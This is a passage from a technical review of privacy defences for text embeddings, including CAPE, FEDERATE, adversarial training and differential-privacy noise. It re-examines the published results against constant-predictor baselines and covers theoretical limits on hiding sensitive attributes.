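As λ rose from 0.1 to 1.5, gender accuracy fell from 60.6 to 55.2 percent, which Plant and colleagues interpret as increased privacy. But always guessing the more common gender would score about five points higher than 55.2 percent. A competent attacker can do the same, so the lower score means only that this classifier had learned badly. Rating accuracy also fell to 72.3 percent, which is lower than always guessing the most common rating would score.

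### Which classifier produced the scores

In the CAPE paper, Plant and colleagues write that they simulate an attack by training a second classifier "along with the target task", and that this classifier contains the gradient reversal layer. They then report scores for the "simulated attacker task", which appear to be the scores of the adversary itself. The paper does not mention training a new attacker on the finished encoder, as Coavoux and colleagues did.

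Scores below the constant predictor's support this reading. A new attacker trained on fixed vectors would normally learn at least to predict the most common class, while an adversary has to keep adjusting to an encoder that is being trained to make it fail. This evidence is indirect, and the introductory page of Plant and colleagues' public code doesn't describe the evaluation. Training a new classifier on the finished encoders' output would settle the question.

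The comparison between encoders may also be uneven. Plant and colleagues write that the noise-only setup omits the attacker classifier, and the undefended setup omits both the classifier and the noise. The attribute scores for those two encoders must then come from a classifier that was added some other way and that neither encoder was trained to defeat. Li and colleagues' results had the same weakness.

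None of this changes the conclusion about gender for CAPE with the corrected noise, because no new attacker could beat 60.5 percent at ε = 0.1. It does matter for the encoder with only an adversary. The drops to 63.2 percent for gender and 18.8 percent for age are the paper's best evidence that adversarial training removed something, but Elazar and Goldberg found that a new attacker could exceed scores of this kind.

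### The follow-up in five languages

In *You Are What You Write*, Plant and colleagues compared CAPE with four other defences on Trustpilot reviews in English, French, German, Danish and Norwegian, and on a mixture of all five languages. They took representations from several pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. The attributes were gender, country and age, with age now split into three groups. The noise had the same fault as before, and its stated ε was 0.1.

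Two of the other defences were noise alone and gradient reversal alone. A third, cross-gradient training, alters each input in the direction that most confuses the attribute classifier and trains the rating classifier on both the original and the altered input. The fourth adds noise to each word's vector and replaces the word with the one whose vector is nearest to the result. It aims for metric differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that allows the outputs for two inputs to differ more when the inputs are further apart.

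Without a defence, the attribute classifiers' F1 scores on the English reviews were almost all different, ranging from 0.668 to 0.779 for gender. With cross-gradient training, all seven encoders had exactly the same three scores: 0.375 for gender, 0.649 for country and 0.449 for age. With gradient reversal, every score was within 0.003 of these. BERT and RoBERTa with noise alone, and GPT-2 with CAPE, had the same scores as the encoders with cross-gradient training.

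Plant and colleagues suggest that the defences made the representations less varied by suppressing traces of writing style. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers ignored their input and always predicted the same class, which would give the same scores with any encoder. Their baseline supports this explanation. It is an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress a text and rebuild it, and its attribute classifiers had the same three F1 scores, with reported accuracies of 53.7, 75.5 and 59.9 percent. A constant predictor with those accuracies has weighted F1 scores of 0.375, 0.650 and 0.449, which match the reported scores to within rounding.

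Plant and colleagues recognise this effect in one case, the country scores for French. They note that guessing alone would achieve the 0.985 that the classifier scored with almost every encoder and defence, because nearly all French reviews came from a single country. But the gender and age scores also repeat across encoders. With cross-gradient training, the classifier scored 0.404 on gender and 0.419 on age with all four French encoders, and 0.528 and 0.328 with all four German ones.

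Plant and colleagues' 2025 journal version reports that the defences are more effective on larger and more complex models. The constant predictor also explains part of this finding. If a defence reduces every classifier to the same minimum score, the drop is largest where the undefended score was highest. With cross-gradient training, the gender score fell by 0.390 for RoBERTa and by 0.299 for GloVe, an older set of word vectors, but both ended at 0.375.

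#### Twenty attribute classifiers

Plant and colleagues then checked whether a more powerful classifier could recover gender from the English BERT representations. They tried 20 networks, with one to five layers of 50 to 500 units. Without a defence, F1 ranged from 0.646 to 0.685. With CAPE, 17 of the 20 scored 0.375, and the others scored 0.394, 0.294 and 0.293.

The two lowest scores, which Plant and colleagues list as reductions of 56 percent, probably come from classifiers that always predicted the rarer gender, rather than from especially strong protection. If the more common gender makes up 53.7 percent of the examples, such a classifier is right 46.3 percent of the time and has a weighted F1 of 0.293.

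Plant and colleagues conclude that the attacker's complexity matters little. The results don't test this well, because nearly all the networks appear to have produced the same output for every input. They also write that the attribute classifiers learn "simultaneously" with the rating classifier, so all 20 networks may have been adversaries of different sizes. An attacker of any size, trained after the encoder was finished, would be a stronger test.

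#### When the noise is weaker

For noise alone, Plant and colleagues measured how well the classifier predicted gender from the English BERT representations as they raised the stated ε.

| Stated ε | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for gender | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.614 | 0.627 | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.671 |

As the stated ε rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the weighted F1 for predicting gender jumps from the constant predictor's score to 0.660, almost the same as the 0.663 of a similar classifier with no noise. This is direct evidence that the stated ε was wrong. At a true ε of 0.5, no classifier could predict gender in these reviews with more than 62.2 percent accuracy, and its weighted F1 could not be noticeably higher than 0.622. With almost 39,000 test reviews, a score of 0.660 can't be due to chance.

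With CAPE, raising ε, which weakens the noise, had only a limited effect on the gender score. Plant and colleagues infer that the adversary still protects privacy when the noise no longer does, so a combined method guarantees a minimum of privacy at any ε. If the score came from the adversary, it only weakly supports the claim of a guarantee, because CAPE with very weak noise is ordinary adversarial training.

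One comparison suggests that some undefended scores were also too low. On the mixed-language reviews, the classifier's F1 for predicting country from multilingual BERT's representations was 0.598 without a defence and 0.860 with noise. Plant and colleagues suggest that the noise pushed the languages further apart. But random noise cannot add information about the country, so a good enough classifier should do at least as well without it. The undefended classifier probably trained poorly, and its score understates the leak.

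#### What each defence cost

The next table gives the F1 score for predicting the rating, averaged over the encoders.

| Reviews | No defence | Gradient reversal | Cross-gradient training | Word replacement | Noise only | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.714 | 0.705 | 0.491 | 0.648 | 0.600 | 0.493 |
| French | 0.574 | 0.564 | 0.362 | 0.575 | 0.411 | 0.369 |
| German | 0.613 | 0.599 | 0.450 | 0.612 | 0.468 | 0.416 |
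| Danish | 0.534 | 0.516 | 0.317 | 0.529 | 0.416 | 0.368 |
| Norwegian | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.424 | 0.551 | 0.441 | 0.424 |
| Mixed | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.484 | not tested | 0.440 | 0.416 |

Gradient reversal lowered the main-task score by at most 0.025. CAPE lowered it by 0.138 to 0.221 and did worse than noise alone in all six collections. Plant and colleagues nevertheless recommend hybrid methods to reduce the damage that noise does to the main task. They argue that the adversary allows a larger ε, but this depends on the adversary providing real protection.

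Word replacement barely reduced task performance outside English, but it also removed little attribute information. For English BERT, it lowered the gender score from 0.737 to 0.653 and raised the country score from 0.749 to 0.798.

The English figures need some caution because the table's average without a defence, 0.714, is higher than the best single score, 0.685, in the paper's earlier comparison of the same seven encoders. Plant and colleagues don't explain the difference.

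In both papers, the experimenters tested only attributes they had chosen in advance. When they used an adversary, they had trained it to predict those same attributes. In the follow-up, Plant and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the noise protects other attributes, and they propose evaluating it on attributes not used in training.

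## FEDERATE, 2022: correct noise tested with separate attackers

The corrected CAPE experiments used an ε of at most 1, too small for any classifier to predict the rating usefully. Maheshwari and colleagues tested their method FEDERATE, which combines noise with an adversary, at values of ε from 8 to 20, and trained a new attacker on each finished encoder's vectors. On two text datasets, FEDERATE hid race and gender much better than adversarial training alone, with little loss of accuracy. But the mathematical guarantee provides almost no protection at these values of ε, so the evidence for privacy comes from the failed attacks.

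### Trainable layers before the noise

FEDERATE passes a pretrained model's vector for a text through two or three trainable layers, then divides the result by its L1 norm and adds noise, as the corrected CAPE does. The main-task classifier and the adversary both take the noisy vector as input. CAPE, as its developers later described it, added the noise before the trainable layers. FEDERATE puts those layers first, so the adversary can influence what goes into the vector before anyone outside sees it.

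The first dataset, Twitter Sentiment, has 200,000 happy or sad tweets with the same dialect-based race labels that Elazar and Goldberg used. The training data have the same 80/20 skew as in their experiments, so an encoder can use race to predict sentiment. This doesn't work on the test data, which are balanced.

The second dataset, Bias in Bios, has 393,423 online biographies. The main task is to predict a person's occupation from 28 options, and the sensitive attribute is gender, which pronouns often reveal directly. Men make up 53.9 percent of the training biographies in the breakdown by occupation and gender in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022), so a predictor that always guessed "male" would be right about 54 percent of the time.

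The attacker was a two-layer network that learned from the vectors of the validation texts and then predicted the attribute for the test texts.

### How many examples the attacker needs

Maheshwari and colleagues used minimum description length to measure how hard the attribute was to learn, because accuracy only measures how well an attacker does in the end. Voita and Titov (2020) adapted this measure to representations in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

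Imagine a sender who knows everyone's vector and gender, and a receiver who knows only the vectors. The sender has to transmit the genders in as few bits as possible. The first 0.1 percent of them cost one bit each. Both sides then train the same classifier on what the receiver has so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after each block until the receiver has every label. With K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

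t₁ log₂ K − sum over later labels of log₂ p(label | vector),

where p comes from the most recently trained classifier. A label that the classifier gave a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one that it gave 0.5 costs a full bit. If the attribute is easy to learn from a few examples, the code is short. A longer code therefore means better privacy.

Voita and Titov showed why this measure can be more informative than accuracy. A classifier using the lowest layer of a language model predicted words' parts of speech with 93.7 percent accuracy. It reached 96.3 percent on tags assigned to words at random, because it could memorise them. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones.

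### Noise did most of the work

The tables show averages over five training runs and, for the attacker, also the spread between runs. The fairness gap on Twitter is the difference between the two groups in how often the classifier recognises happy tweets. On Bias in Bios, it is the root mean square of such gaps over the 28 occupations. "Projection" is iterative nullspace projection, which removes directions that linear classifiers use to predict the attribute.

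| Twitter Sentiment | Main-task accuracy | Fairness gap | Attacker's accuracy (race) | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.1 | 26.3 | 86.6 ± 0.8 | 15.2 |
| One adversary | 75.2 | 5.0 | 88.1 ± 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Three varied adversaries | 75.3 | 2.1 | 88.0 ± 0.5 | 15.9 |
| Projection | 67.6 | 9.2 | 80.3 ± 2.5 | 24.8 |
| Noise only | 71.5 | 21.2 | 66.3 ± 3.6 | 21.1 |
| FEDERATE | 75.2 | 1.8 | 61.7 ± 5.1 | 22.9 |
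| Random guessing | 50.0 | 0 | not given | 31.3 |

| Bias in Bios | Main-task accuracy | Fairness gap | Attacker's accuracy (gender) | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.3 | 15.9 | 75.9 ± 2.7 | 174.0 |
| One adversary | 79.0 | 13.1 | 69.5 ± 1.6 | 206.8 |
| Three varied adversaries | 79.3 | 13.4 | 68.2 ± 1.1 | 222.4 |
| Projection | 76.0 | 12.8 | 59.9 ± 0.1 | 253.4 |
| Noise only | 77.9 | 13.9 | 62.2 ± 1.0 | 241.2 |
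| FEDERATE | 77.8 | 11.0 | 56.9 ± 1.0 | 257.9 |
| Random guessing | 3.5 | 0 | not given | 265.4 |

On Twitter, noise alone lowered the attacker's accuracy by 20.3 points, and adding the adversary lowered it by another 4.6. The second drop is no larger than the spread between runs, so this comparison alone can't rule out chance. But FEDERATE also leaked 3.7 to 12.7 points less than noise alone at all five values of ε for which Maheshwari and colleagues list both. On Bias in Bios, the adversary's effect is clearer in the table, where it lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, but at equal ε it lowered accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.7 points. The noise-only encoders in the table may have had weaker noise.

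FEDERATE's advantage over noise alone did not extend to the two datasets without text. On CelebA, which describes photographs of faces by their attributes, the attacker predicted gender with 59.0 percent accuracy against noise alone and 65.5 percent against FEDERATE. On census records, the figures were 68.1 and 70.3 percent.

The two privacy measures give conflicting results for projection on Twitter. Projection has the longest description length of any defence, meaning that race took more examples to learn, but with enough examples the attacker still reached 80.3 percent accuracy. Maheshwari and colleagues write that FEDERATE beats projection on every measure, but it doesn't beat projection on description length here.

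For each method, the selected model was the fairest of those within one point of the best validation accuracy. This favours FEDERATE more on fairness than on privacy, because leakage was not used in the selection. FEDERATE had 150 combinations of ε and λ to choose from, while the single adversary had about 15 values of λ. On Twitter, the attacker's accuracy against FEDERATE stayed between 60.4 and 62.3 percent as the one-point limit was varied from 0 to 10.

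### Fair predictions from vectors that reveal race

Training with one adversary cut the fairness gap on Twitter from 26.3 to 5.0 points, but the attacker predicted race slightly better than before. Both can happen because fairness depends on what the main-task classifier uses, while leakage depends on everything in the vector. Suppose a vector has one number for sentiment and one for race. A sentiment classifier that ignores the race number can treat both groups alike, but an attacker can still read race perfectly from the vector.

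Han and colleagues also trained an attacker to predict race from the sentiment classifier's output. Adding an adversary to the classifier's training lowered the attacker's accuracy from 70.1 to 61.5 percent. Adversarial training had weakened the link between race and the prediction, although race remained in the hidden vector. This also explains why the adversary raised main-task accuracy from 72.1 to 75.2 percent. A classifier that relies less on race loses less accuracy when the correlation between race and sentiment disappears in the test data.

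Shen and colleagues tested one method that gives the classifier the writer's race directly and trains it on balanced data. An attacker could then predict race every time, but the fairness score on tweets rose from 61.2 to 90.1 out of 100. Another method lowered the attacker's accuracy on biographies from 98.0 to 76.3 percent, but fairness fell slightly, from 85.1 to 84.3. Across all their methods, they found almost no correlation between leakage and fairness. They calculated this from only five groups of methods, but the first example shows that a fair classifier can use a vector that leaks completely.

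Elazar and Goldberg prove that if the data are balanced and the vector leaks nothing, the classifier satisfies three standard definitions of fairness. No encoder here came close to zero leakage, and the proof does not cover partial reductions. *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence* (2023) also treats fairness and low leakage as separate goals. Its method makes predictions statistically less dependent on the attribute, and giving this aim more weight reduced leakage on both datasets but lowered accuracy. A successor, *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025), pursues fairness in a similar way, without noise.

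### What an ε of 8 to 20 allows

Even at ε = 8, the strongest setting in the search, an attacker could guess an evenly split attribute with 99.97 percent accuracy without violating the guarantee. The encoders in the Bias in Bios table probably had even weaker guarantees, since their average accuracy of 77.8 percent is close to the 77.9 percent reported for FEDERATE at ε = 16 and higher than the 76.8 percent at ε = 14.

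A simple code shows how much information can pass through this noise. Suppose the encoder gives each class its own coordinate, set to 1 with all others at 0, and the receiver picks the largest noisy coordinate. At ε = 8, this recovers the right class about 97 percent of the time with two classes, but only about 70 percent of the time with 28. At ε = 16, it works about 99 percent of the time even with 28 classes. Similarly, in the experiments, accuracy on Twitter, which has two classes, hardly changed with ε, while accuracy on Bias in Bios, which has 28, fell to 64.8 percent at ε = 8.

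Gender also has two classes in these data, so an encoder could transmit it through the same noise with about 97 percent reliability. The trained encoders apparently did not, probably because the absolute values in each vector must add up to 1 before noise is added, so any part used for gender is unavailable for occupation. Training for the main task alone therefore favours dropping information the task doesn't need. This would explain why noise protected well even without an adversary, but that protection depends on how training turned out, and the guarantee would still hold if an encoder did transmit gender.

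### What a stronger attacker might recover

Shen and colleagues attacked encoders trained on the same two datasets and found much more gender information in the biographies.

| Attacker's accuracy on gender, Bias in Bios | Maheshwari and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.9 | 98.0 |
| Projection | 59.9 | 97.6 |
| Three varied adversaries | 68.2 | 88.6 |

Both groups started from BERT's vectors, but the layers on top differed, so the encoders may have kept different amounts of information. The attackers' training data may also matter, since Shen and colleagues seem to have used the large training set, while Maheshwari and colleagues used the smaller validation set. The attacker's design probably matters less, because eight non-linear attackers in the Shen study all scored between 97.8 and 98.0 percent against the undefended encoder, and even a linear one reached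 96.6. Shen and colleagues did not test FEDERATE, so its performance against these attackers is unknown.

The two-layer attacker's 56.9 percent accuracy probably understates how much gender information remains in FEDERATE's noisy vector. By Shen and colleagues' counts, guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation would be right 62.7 percent of the time. FEDERATE's classifier predicts the occupation correctly from the noisy vector 77.8 percent of the time. An attacker who guessed gender from these predictions would score roughly 60 percent, assuming the guesses are right half the time when the predicted occupation is wrong. The exact figure depends on which occupations the classifier confuses, but an attacker with the full vector should do at least as well.

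An attacker who can run the encoder could also collect many noisy vectors for the same labelled text. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* calculates that ten such vectors, each with 768 numbers and Gaussian noise, are enough to estimate the noise scale to within about 0.85 percent. Averaging them also gives the attacker cleaner training examples, although the victim's own vector stays noisy. Maheshwari and colleagues do not describe this attack.

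### Later combinations of noise and adversaries

Chouchane, Kerenciler and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Adversarial Auto-Encoder to Protect Gender in Voice Biometrics*, applied the combination to vectors that identify speakers by voice. They limited each vector's L1 norm to 18.35 and set the sensitivity to twice that limit, which avoids the error in CAPE's noise. They measured the attacker's success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man (0.5 for guessing).

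Training with an adversary alone left gender almost fully exposed, with an AUC of 0.98. Adding noise at ε = 15 during training, but not when using the encoder, lowered the AUC to 0.55 and raised the error rate for verifying speakers from 1.1 percent on the original vectors to 8.1 percent. Adding noise during use as well lowered the AUC to 0.50, but raised the error rate by about 20 more points. Adding noise only during use quickly destroyed all useful information, which suggests that an encoder has to learn to work with the noise.

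However, their attacker had trained only on clean vectors, so it may have failed because the defence changed how the vectors encode gender. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026), which tests differentially private rewriting of texts, calls this a static attacker. It also uses an adaptive attacker, which applies the defence to its training texts before learning from them. The FEDERATE attacker was closer to the adaptive one, since it learned from the protected encoder's output.

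Two methods from 2026 focus on how the noise is distributed. *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings of Text with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (2026) learns a distribution over a document's vectors and releases a random sample from it. SPARSE, the method in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026), adds more noise to the dimensions that reveal a concept the user chooses, such as a medical condition, and less to the others. Like adversarial training, it best protects information that someone has specified in advance.

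## Attributes tied to the task, and attributes nobody listed

A better adversary or better-placed noise can help an encoder hide more information about gender. But if gender and the rating are correlated, a vector that predicts the rating well also reveals something about gender. And training against a gender adversary doesn't teach the encoder to remove other facts about the writer that the defender never listed.

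### What a correct label gives away

Suppose half of a shop's reviewers are satisfied, and women wrote 80 percent of the satisfied reviews and 20 percent of the dissatisfied ones, the same skew that Elazar and Goldberg built into their unbalanced tweets. Suppose also that an encoder keeps only the correct label, satisfied or dissatisfied, so its vector is a single bit. An attacker who guesses "woman" for every satisfied customer and "man" for every dissatisfied one is right 80 percent of the time. Without the bit, the attacker would be right 50 percent of the time, because half of the reviewers are women. No adversary can remove this bit without removing the rating, which the server needs.

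Hiding gender completely would limit the rating classifier's accuracy here. If the vector contains no information about gender, the classifier must predict "satisfied" for the same share r of women and men. But 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men are satisfied. The classifier therefore gets at least |0.8 − r| of the women and |r − 0.2| of the men wrong, and these two error rates add up to at least 0.6 for any r. With equal numbers of women and men, it can classify at most 70 percent of reviews correctly.

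For partial protection, define the attacker's advantage as the difference between how often a classifier answers "woman" for women and how often it does so for men, using the best possible classifier. The advantage is 1 for a perfect attacker and 0 for a constant predictor, however unequal the classes. The rating classifier's rate of "satisfied" answers can't differ between the groups by more than this advantage, so

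0.6 ≤ (error rate for women) + (error rate for men) + advantage.

The best attacker's accuracy is (1 + advantage) / 2, so rating accuracy can exceed it by at most 20 points in this example.

| Best attacker's accuracy on gender | Highest possible rating accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 80% or more | 100% |

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a general trade-off of this kind. They assume that the task label and the attribute each have two values, that the rating classifier and the attacker see only the representation, and that the attacker can use any classifier at all. Let E₀ and E₁ be the main-task error rates in the two groups. Let J be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' label distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if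 they don't overlap. Whenever the advantage is at most J,

E₀ + E₁ ≥ ½ × (√J − √advantage)².

The result holds however the encoder is trained. If both groups have the same mix of labels, J is 0 and the theorem doesn't imply any loss of accuracy.

The bound is loose, however. In the example J is 0.278, so for an advantage of zero the formula requires a combined error of at least 0.139, which would allow 93 percent accuracy, although the true maximum is 70 percent. The stronger limit follows from steps in Zhao and colleagues' proof. The difference is also large in the census records they used, where 31.2 percent of one gender and 11.4 percent of the other had a high income. With gender perfectly hidden, the direct argument shows that the two error rates must add up to at least 19.9 percentage points, while the published formula guarantees only 2.2.

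They also proved a minimum error rate for any attacker, which depends on how uncertain the attribute remains given the vector. In their experiments, they estimated that uncertainty from the loss of the best attribute classifier they could train. The resulting guarantee may be too optimistic, because a new attacker can do better than that classifier, as Elazar and Goldberg found.

No method hid the attribute without some loss on the main task, either on the census records or on photographs of faces. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial methods, including gradient reversal, offered a better trade-off than two forms of differential privacy.

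### Why an adversary may remove the wrong thing

Correlation also makes the adversary less reliable. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier may use features that are merely correlated with an attribute, even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose a vector has one number for gender and one for the rating, and the training data contain four kinds of reviewer.

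| Reviewer | Gender number | Rating number |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied woman | 1 | 1 |
| Dissatisfied man | −1 | −1 |
| Dissatisfied woman | 3 | −1 |
| Satisfied man | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the gender number is enough to identify every woman. But many training methods push a classifier toward the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest example. If the classifier uses only the gender number, the nearest examples are 1 away from the boundary. If it uses the sum of both numbers, every example is 1.41 away. The widest-margin classifier therefore gives the rating as much weight as gender.

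Now a defender removes the direction that this classifier uses, as nullspace projection does. Only the difference between the two numbers remains, which is 0 for satisfied women and dissatisfied men, 4 for dissatisfied women and −4 for satisfied men. The rating, which the main task needs, is lost for the first two groups, and gender can still be read from the other two.

Kumar and colleagues analysed adversarial training with a fixed encoder followed by a trainable linear layer and linear classifiers. Under their assumptions, some representation that keeps features of the attribute separates the main-task classes by a wider margin than a clean representation, which has none of those features. The adversary is equally accurate on both. With further conditions on the examples nearest the boundary, the representation that keeps the features also has the lower combined loss, so training favours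 it.

Real encoders don't satisfy all these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments with fine-tuned RoBERTa models. They varied how often the task label and the attribute agreed, and measured how much each main-task classifier relied on the attribute. To measure this, they tested each classifier on texts that break the correlation and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained without the correlation.

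On the tweets labelled by gender and by race, adversarial training did not noticeably reduce this reliance. It did better on MultiNLI, where the main task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another and the attribute was whether the text contained negation words such as "nobody". Even there, the reliance stayed well above zero, and the adversary's accuracy fell only to about the rate at which the two labels agreed, the same floor as the 80 percent in the earlier example. When Kumar and colleagues started from a classifier that hardly used negation words, adversarial training made it use them more.

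Projection did worse. It eventually lowered main-task accuracy below 60 percent on both sets of tweets whenever the labels were correlated, although the classifiers it was applied to did not use the attribute at all. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On synthetic text, a classifier already relied on the attribute more when its accuracy began to drop than it had at the start.

These experiments measure what the main-task classifier uses, not what the vector leaks. Kumar and colleagues criticise Elazar and Goldberg for counting it as a failure when an attribute is present in the vector but unused, although that is the right standard for privacy. The theory matters for privacy because adversarial training may act mainly on information about the rating and leave traces of gender unrelated to it.

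### What encoders learn beyond their task

A defender who overcame these difficulties for gender would still have protected only gender. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov trained models on simple tasks and then tested whether their representations also revealed a sensitive attribute. In the two text experiments, that attribute was the author's identity. One model was trained to predict the writer's age from tweets by 151 people, and the other to predict the review score from Yelp reviews by 137 people.

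The adversarially trained encoders were tested with an ordinary attack and then a stronger one. In the stronger attack, the attacker trains a separate model to recognise authors directly from labelled texts. A small network then learns to convert each defended vector into that model's internal features for the same text, and the attacker classifies the result. The table gives accuracies in percent.

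| What the classifier predicts | Most common class | No defence | With adversary | With adversary, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: age (main task) | 45.2 | 76.2 | 58.0 | |
| Tweets: author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 |
| Yelp: score (main task) | 42.6 | 57.8 | 56.8 | |
| Yelp: author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 |

On the tweets, adversarial training removed more than half of the main task's advantage over guessing but only about an eighth of the attacker's. Part of this leak may be unavoidable, because each author has one age, so a vector that reveals the age also narrows down the authors. Correlation explains much less of the leak on Yelp, where score and author were only weakly associated. The defence reduced accuracy only slightly there, but the stronger attack recovered most of the information that the adversary had seemed to remove. Converting a vector cannot add information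 about its author, so the ordinary attacker must have missed some of the information the vector already held.

Giving the adversary a larger weight reduced main-task accuracy on the tweets and hardly affected the attacker, and on Yelp it made authors easier to identify. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary may have overpowered the training.

Their most direct evidence about unlisted attributes comes from photographs. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then attacked the representations of faces of four races. The attacker identified race with 60.8 to 62.0 percent accuracy, compared with 62.2 percent when the encoder had trained on all four races. Always guessing the most common race would have scored 42.5 percent. An adversary could not have learned to remove race from these encoders, because all the training faces were of the same race. The features that help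 to recognise gender apparently also help to recognise race.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning is intrinsic to some tasks. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that the two kinds of defence they tried either failed to remove the attribute or seriously damaged performance on the main task. No one tested CAPE's noise on unlisted attributes, as Plant and colleagues acknowledged.

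### Can a vector reveal the task and nothing else?

Some defenders have hoped for a representation that contains what the task needs and nothing more, an idea called least-privilege learning. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, gave it a precise form and proved a limit. They don't blame an encoder for what the label itself gives away, such as the 80 percent in the first example. A leak is whatever an attacker gains from the vector on top of the true label. The theorem has five premises:

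1. The possible texts, labels and attributes are finite in number. This is harmless for texts of limited length.
2. The encoder computes the vector from the text alone, possibly with random noise.
3. Every text has some chance, however small, of carrying every label. This is plausible for star ratings, since a customer can write an angry review and click on five stars by mistake.
4. The attacker makes the best guess that the vector and the label allow, with full knowledge of the statistics and no limit on computation.
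5. Any property of the text or its label counts as an attribute, whether or not it has a name or could harm anyone.

The theorem compares two ratios. The first is an attacker's accuracy with the vector and the label, divided by their accuracy with the label alone. The second is the main-task classifier's accuracy, divided by the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If the first ratio stays below some limit for every attribute, the second must stay below it too. For example, if two ratings are equally common and a classifier predicts them with 80 percent accuracy, its ratio is 1.6. There must then be some attribute that an attacker is at least 1.6 times as likely to guess correctly with the vector and the label as with the label alone.

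The proof relies on a constructed attribute that comes close to identifying the exact text, so the attribute need not be gender or anything else a person would recognise. Suppose a million reviews are equally likely, and the encoder outputs one bit that splits them into two groups. The bit doubles an attacker's chance of naming the exact review, from one in a million to two in a million. Stadler and colleagues then show that knowing the label does not lower the largest possible ratio, because, by the third premise, the label rules out no text.

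The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee that a useful vector reveals "nothing else". Such a vector could still hide gender, age and race, and the unavoidable leak need not be large in absolute terms or harmful. The theorem also doesn't apply when the text fully determines the label, because the third premise then fails. In that case an encoder can send the label alone, and Stadler and colleagues prove that the vector leaks nothing beyond it.

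They also conclude that least-privilege learning cannot offer an alternative to local differential privacy that loses less accuracy. This goes further than the theorem, because the least-privilege requirement is weaker and can allow more accuracy at the same numerical limit. For example, a phone might be able to tell almost certainly which of two equally common ratings a review carries, and then randomly report the correct rating 80 percent of the time and the other rating 20 percent of the time. The least-privilege ratio is then 1.6, while the differential privacy ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A differential privacy limit of 1.6 would allow at most 61.5 percent accuracy.

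The experiments show leaks of a more familiar kind than the theorem requires. Stadler and colleagues trained image models on 13,143 face photographs, using 12 attributes in turn as the main task and the rest as targets for an attacker. For every task, the attacker's ratio for at least one other attribute exceeded the task's ratio. They then used gradient reversal against whichever attribute leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but each time another attribute's ratio still exceeded the task's. They found similar results on two tabular datasets but did not test text.

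### How defenders reply

One option is to protect only the attributes that someone has named. The objections from *Overlearning* and the least-privilege theorem are then much weaker, because the user no longer expects every attribute to be protected. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* takes this approach by adding noise, and reports less leakage and better results on downstream tasks than two differentially private methods across six datasets.

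Hiding one attribute can remove little information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the maximum information a representation can keep once the attribute is completely gone. The paper assumes a finite set of possible representations, none of which occurs in more than one group before erasure. For 1,024 equally likely reviews, half by women, the maximum is nine bits out of ten. An encoder can reach it by pairing each woman's review with a man's and giving both the same vector.

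But the missing bit can matter. If 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men are satisfied, at least 60 percent of the pairs must match a satisfied reviewer with a dissatisfied one. A classifier can do no better than chance on those pairs, so its accuracy is at most 40 + 30 = 70 percent, as before. Naming the attribute solves the problem of unlisted attributes, but the attribute's correlation with the task still limits accuracy.

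Another way to handle correlation between gender and the task label is to count only what the vector reveals about gender beyond that label. In the example, an attacker who knows that a customer is satisfied will guess "woman" anyway, so the defender tries only to keep the vector from helping to tell satisfied women from satisfied men. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this aim conflicts with hiding gender across all customers. Suppose a score averages 1 for satisfied customers and 0 for dissatisfied ones, regardless of gender. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2. To make those two averages equal, the defender has to shift the scores of women and men who gave the same rating by different amounts, so the scores then differ by gender within each rating.

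He and colleagues tested both aims on image vectors from 19,237 chest X-rays. The main task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. One method made the average vectors of images with and without a tube equal over all images, and the other did so separately for each diagnosis. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

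| Prediction | Original vectors | Equal averages overall | Equal averages within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

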